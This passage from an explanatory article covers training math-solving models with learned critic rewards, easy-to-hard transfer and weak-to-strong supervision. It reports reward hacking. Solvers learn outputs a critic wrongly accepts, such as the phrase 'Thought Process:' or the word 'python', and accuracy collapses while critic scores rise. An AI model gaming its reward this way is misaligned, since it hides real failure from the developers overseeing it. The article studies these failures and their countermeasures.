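If a critic accepts 70% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, 84% of the solutions it accepts are correct when the solver succeeds 60% of the time. That share falls to 28% when the solver succeeds 10% of the time, and to about 3% when it succeeds 1% of the time. To keep the share at 84% with a 10% success rate, the critic would have to reject 98.5% of wrong solutions while accepting 70% of correct ones.

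The same critic can still improve a vote. Suppose 100 attempts at a hard problem include 10 with the right answer and 15 with the most common wrong one, so a majority vote chooses the wrong answer. After the critic filters the attempts, about 7 with the right answer remain and only about 3 with that wrong answer. The right answer now wins, even though most of the accepted solutions reach one wrong answer or another. This would explain why Sun and colleagues saw the largest benefit from weighted voting on hard problems.

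Reinforcement learning can also work when most accepted solutions are wrong, because it compares solutions to the same problem. If 10% of solutions are correct, this critic gives an average reward of 0.25. Correct solutions average 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20, so training makes correct solutions more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a critic whose errors are random. If $p$ is the share of wrong solutions, it changes at the rate

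$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $J$ decides the direction. It is 0.5 for the critic above, at any success rate, so the solver should improve. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small coding model, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

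The solver's speed of improvement still depends on its success rate. By this equation, the example critic would initially improve a solver about six times more slowly at a 10% success rate than at 60%, and about 470 times more slowly at 1%. If the solver never writes a correct solution, the critic has none to reward and the solver can't improve this way.

### How training makes a critic's errors worse

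The hopeful result depends on the errors being random. A real critic's errors usually follow patterns, and training increases whatever patterns earn reward.

Suppose 6% of the solver's wrong solutions share a feature that the same critic tends to accept, such as a confident check at the end of every step. The critic accepts 95% of these and 15% of the other wrong solutions, so it still rejects about 80% of wrong solutions overall. The solver then learns to imitate exactly the mix of solutions that the critic accepted, writes new ones, and repeats the process.

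| Rounds of training | Solutions that are correct | Solutions the critic accepts | Wrong solutions the critic rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 28% | 47% | 62% |
| 2 | 42% | 71% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 82% | 10% |
| 4 | 35% | 86% | 6% |

The critic never changes in this example. Its rejection rate falls sharply because the solver stops writing the wrong solutions the critic catches and writes more of those it misses. After two rounds, $J$ has fallen just below zero, and accuracy starts to drop while the critic's approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the critic's scores would see steady progress.

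Experiments show the same pattern. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained solvers on GSM8K and MATH with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the only reward, and compared them with solvers trained on known answers.

| Solver | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Known answers | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.3% |
| | PRM only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
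| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Known answers | 92.3% | 61.7% | 30.7% |
| | PRM only | 92.0% | 61.0% | 30.7% |

The smaller solver lost more than half its accuracy on all three tests, while the larger one barely changed. In a separate run on hard problems, the PRM's scores climbed quickly but the share of right answers stayed almost flat. Agrawal and colleagues also scored the solutions with a second critic, Math-Shepherd. Solutions from the solver trained only on the Qwen PRM's reward averaged 0.51 under that PRM and 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. Solutions from their own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, with about the same small share of right answers. So the PRM-only solver had mostly learned to raise one critic's scores.

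A critic that is better at finding errors can still be a riskier reward. The Qwen PRM's first-error F1 on Omni-MATH is nearly three times Math-Shepherd's. But when Math-Shepherd was the only reward, the solver, apparently also the 1.5-billion-parameter one, scored 36.2% on MATH-500, compared with 14.2% with the Qwen PRM.

Exploitation is more likely on harder problems because the critic's scores are already less accurate there. Agrawal and colleagues found that the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on OlympiadBench, where many correct solutions got low scores.

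*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the solver can learn to trigger can stop or destroy progress. In one controlled arithmetic task, the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the solver's final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another study, 94% of a solver's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which a model judge accepted as a correct answer.

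The review also describes a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or lower left the solver worse than before training, while those with at least 92% accuracy improved it. A judge with 81% accuracy on a balanced test has a $J$ of 0.62, so random errors at that rate should only have slowed the solver's improvement.

Solvers don't always find a critic's weaknesses, though. A solver can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes triggers that error by chance. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), solvers from three model families trained against software tests that let some faulty programs through. The share of programs that were faulty but passed didn't grow in any family. But those tests check what a program does, and a critic that reads an argument may be easier to influence through style.

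Sun and colleagues' solvers may have avoided a collapse partly because the reward on easy problems still depended on known answers. A habit that earned high scores from the critic but led to wrong answers would have lost reward on those problems. The solvers' style did change. After PPO, one PRM800K solver wrote short lines that mostly began with "So", as in "So $s^3 = 1$. So $s = 1$." That problem asks for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The solver answered 6 instead of 864, the same mistake it made before training.

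### Keeping the critic up to date

Known answers are the most direct protection. Agrawal and colleagues' method uses the PRM only when every sampled solution to a problem has the wrong answer. In that case, the solver learns nothing from answer checking alone, because all the solutions get the same reward. Before training, the smaller solver got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

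The method prevented the collapse, but it raised OlympiadBench accuracy only from 15.3% to 15.5% for the smaller solver and from 30.7% to 31.0% for the larger one. It also needs the answers to the hard problems to confirm that every attempt failed. In the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, occasional correct rewards were of limited help. When they were used every 10 training steps, progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing a collapse required them every 2 steps.

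Another approach is to keep training the critic on the solver's latest work, as RL Tango did. This closes loopholes as the solver finds them, but the critic needs correct labels for the new solutions. Continued training can also introduce new failures. In *$V_1$*, a critic trained alongside its solver could end up giving every solution a middling score, such as 0.5, until the researchers stopped rewarding such scores.

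The strongest 2026 result for critic rewards comes from outside mathematics. *RLAnything* (2026) reports that a computer-use agent did better when its only rewards were step scores from an optimized reward model than when its rewards came from scripts that checked whether it had completed the task. In mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that critics can help with olympiad proofs, but its critic learned from expert-graded proofs at that level, not from easy problems.

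Developers can also try to create labeled hard problems instead of relying on transfer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) starts from MATH problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solves at least 75% of the time. A second copy of the model learns to write harder problems, a verifier checks them, and the solver trains on the results. The difficulty then becomes verifying that the hard new problems are valid.

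In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the critic learns only from easy problems and then supplies the reward on hard ones. No published 2026 study seems to repeat the full experiment with a modern reasoning model as the solver.

### Do solvers themselves transfer?

A critic would be less necessary if training a solver on easy problems were enough. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often nearly is. They tested models on hard questions after training them on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none. If $E$, $H$ and $U$ are the three accuracies, the *supervision gap recovered* is

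$$\frac{E - U}{H - U}$$

so 100% means that easy training data worked as well as hard data. Their "training" included putting a few worked examples in the prompt, as well as fine-tuning. For Llama-2-70B, the figure was usually between 70% and 100% on four sets of science, trivia and math questions. Transfer was weaker when they fine-tuned on GSM8K, with two- and three-step problems as the easy set and problems of six or more steps as the hard set.

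The share recovered also fell as the difficulty gap widened. On college science and math questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% and those from third-grade science 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, much as a few critiques of MATH solutions seem to have done for ThinkPRM. They also found that easy data could beat hard data when the hard labels contained twice as many errors, for instance 20% instead of 10%. Outcome labels are prone to such errors on hard problems, where solutions with right answers often contain flawed reasoning.

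Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had actually performed, using a model from educational testing. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

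Researchers sorted each of six datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Qwen models transferred moderately well, while Llama models showed no gain on most groups.

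Kordi and colleagues argue that the studies by Hase and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues may have overestimated transfer, because human ratings don't identify which problems are hard for models. On MATH, the number of steps in a solution barely correlated with difficulty for models (−0.08). The robot problem's level 5 rating, for example, looks doubtful. But on average, problems with higher MATH levels are harder for models. The 7-billion-parameter solver that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on all levels of PRM800K solved 32% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones.

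The two solver studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Hase and colleagues compare training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare training on easy data with no training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on *any* group. In such a case, easy data can be as good as hard data because the model learns nothing from either. Each group in GSM8K and MATH had only about 130 questions, and five passes over so few examples may have damaged models that developers had already tuned carefully.

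Sun and colleagues' results for solvers fit the more hopeful view. The 7-billion-parameter solver got 32 hard problems right after fine-tuning on easy PRM800K solutions, compared with 26 after fine-tuning on all levels. This also weakens their argument that critics transfer better than solvers, since the solver did no worse on this measure when fine-tuned only on easy problems.

Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues trained a critic, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether easy labels are enough to train one.

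### The difference from weak-to-strong supervision

Easy-to-hard transfer is easily confused with *weak-to-strong* supervision, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. In their experiments, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. These labels cover the hard problems, but some are wrong, and the hope is that the stronger model will learn the task without copying the mistakes. In easy-to-hard transfer, the labels are reliable but cover only easy problems, and the hope is that the model's skill will extend to harder ones.

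A weak supervisor may make consistent errors that the stronger model learns to reproduce. Training on easy problems can fail even when every label is correct, because the labels may leave out the kinds of reasoning that hard problems require.

Sun and colleagues' method combines easy-to-hard generalization with weak supervision once it uses the critic to reward solutions. The critic is trained on easy problems, but its scores on levels 4 and 5 are unreliable labels on hard problems, like those of a weak supervisor. The setup is even closer to weak supervision if the critic is also smaller than the solver, as in the test with a 7-billion-parameter critic and a 34-billion-parameter solver. Reinforcement learning adds a danger that training on a fixed set of weak labels doesn't have. The solver keeps producing new solutions, so it can find some that the critic misjudges in ways it never would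 have on the original set.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the easy-to-hard approach for research tasks with no clear right answer, such as designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is behaving honestly. It argues that a developer could train on a similar task that is easier to mark, but success there provides information only about that setting. Mathematics is a more favorable case because researchers can hide the answers to hard problems during training, then use them to check whether the solutions the critic approved reached the right answer.
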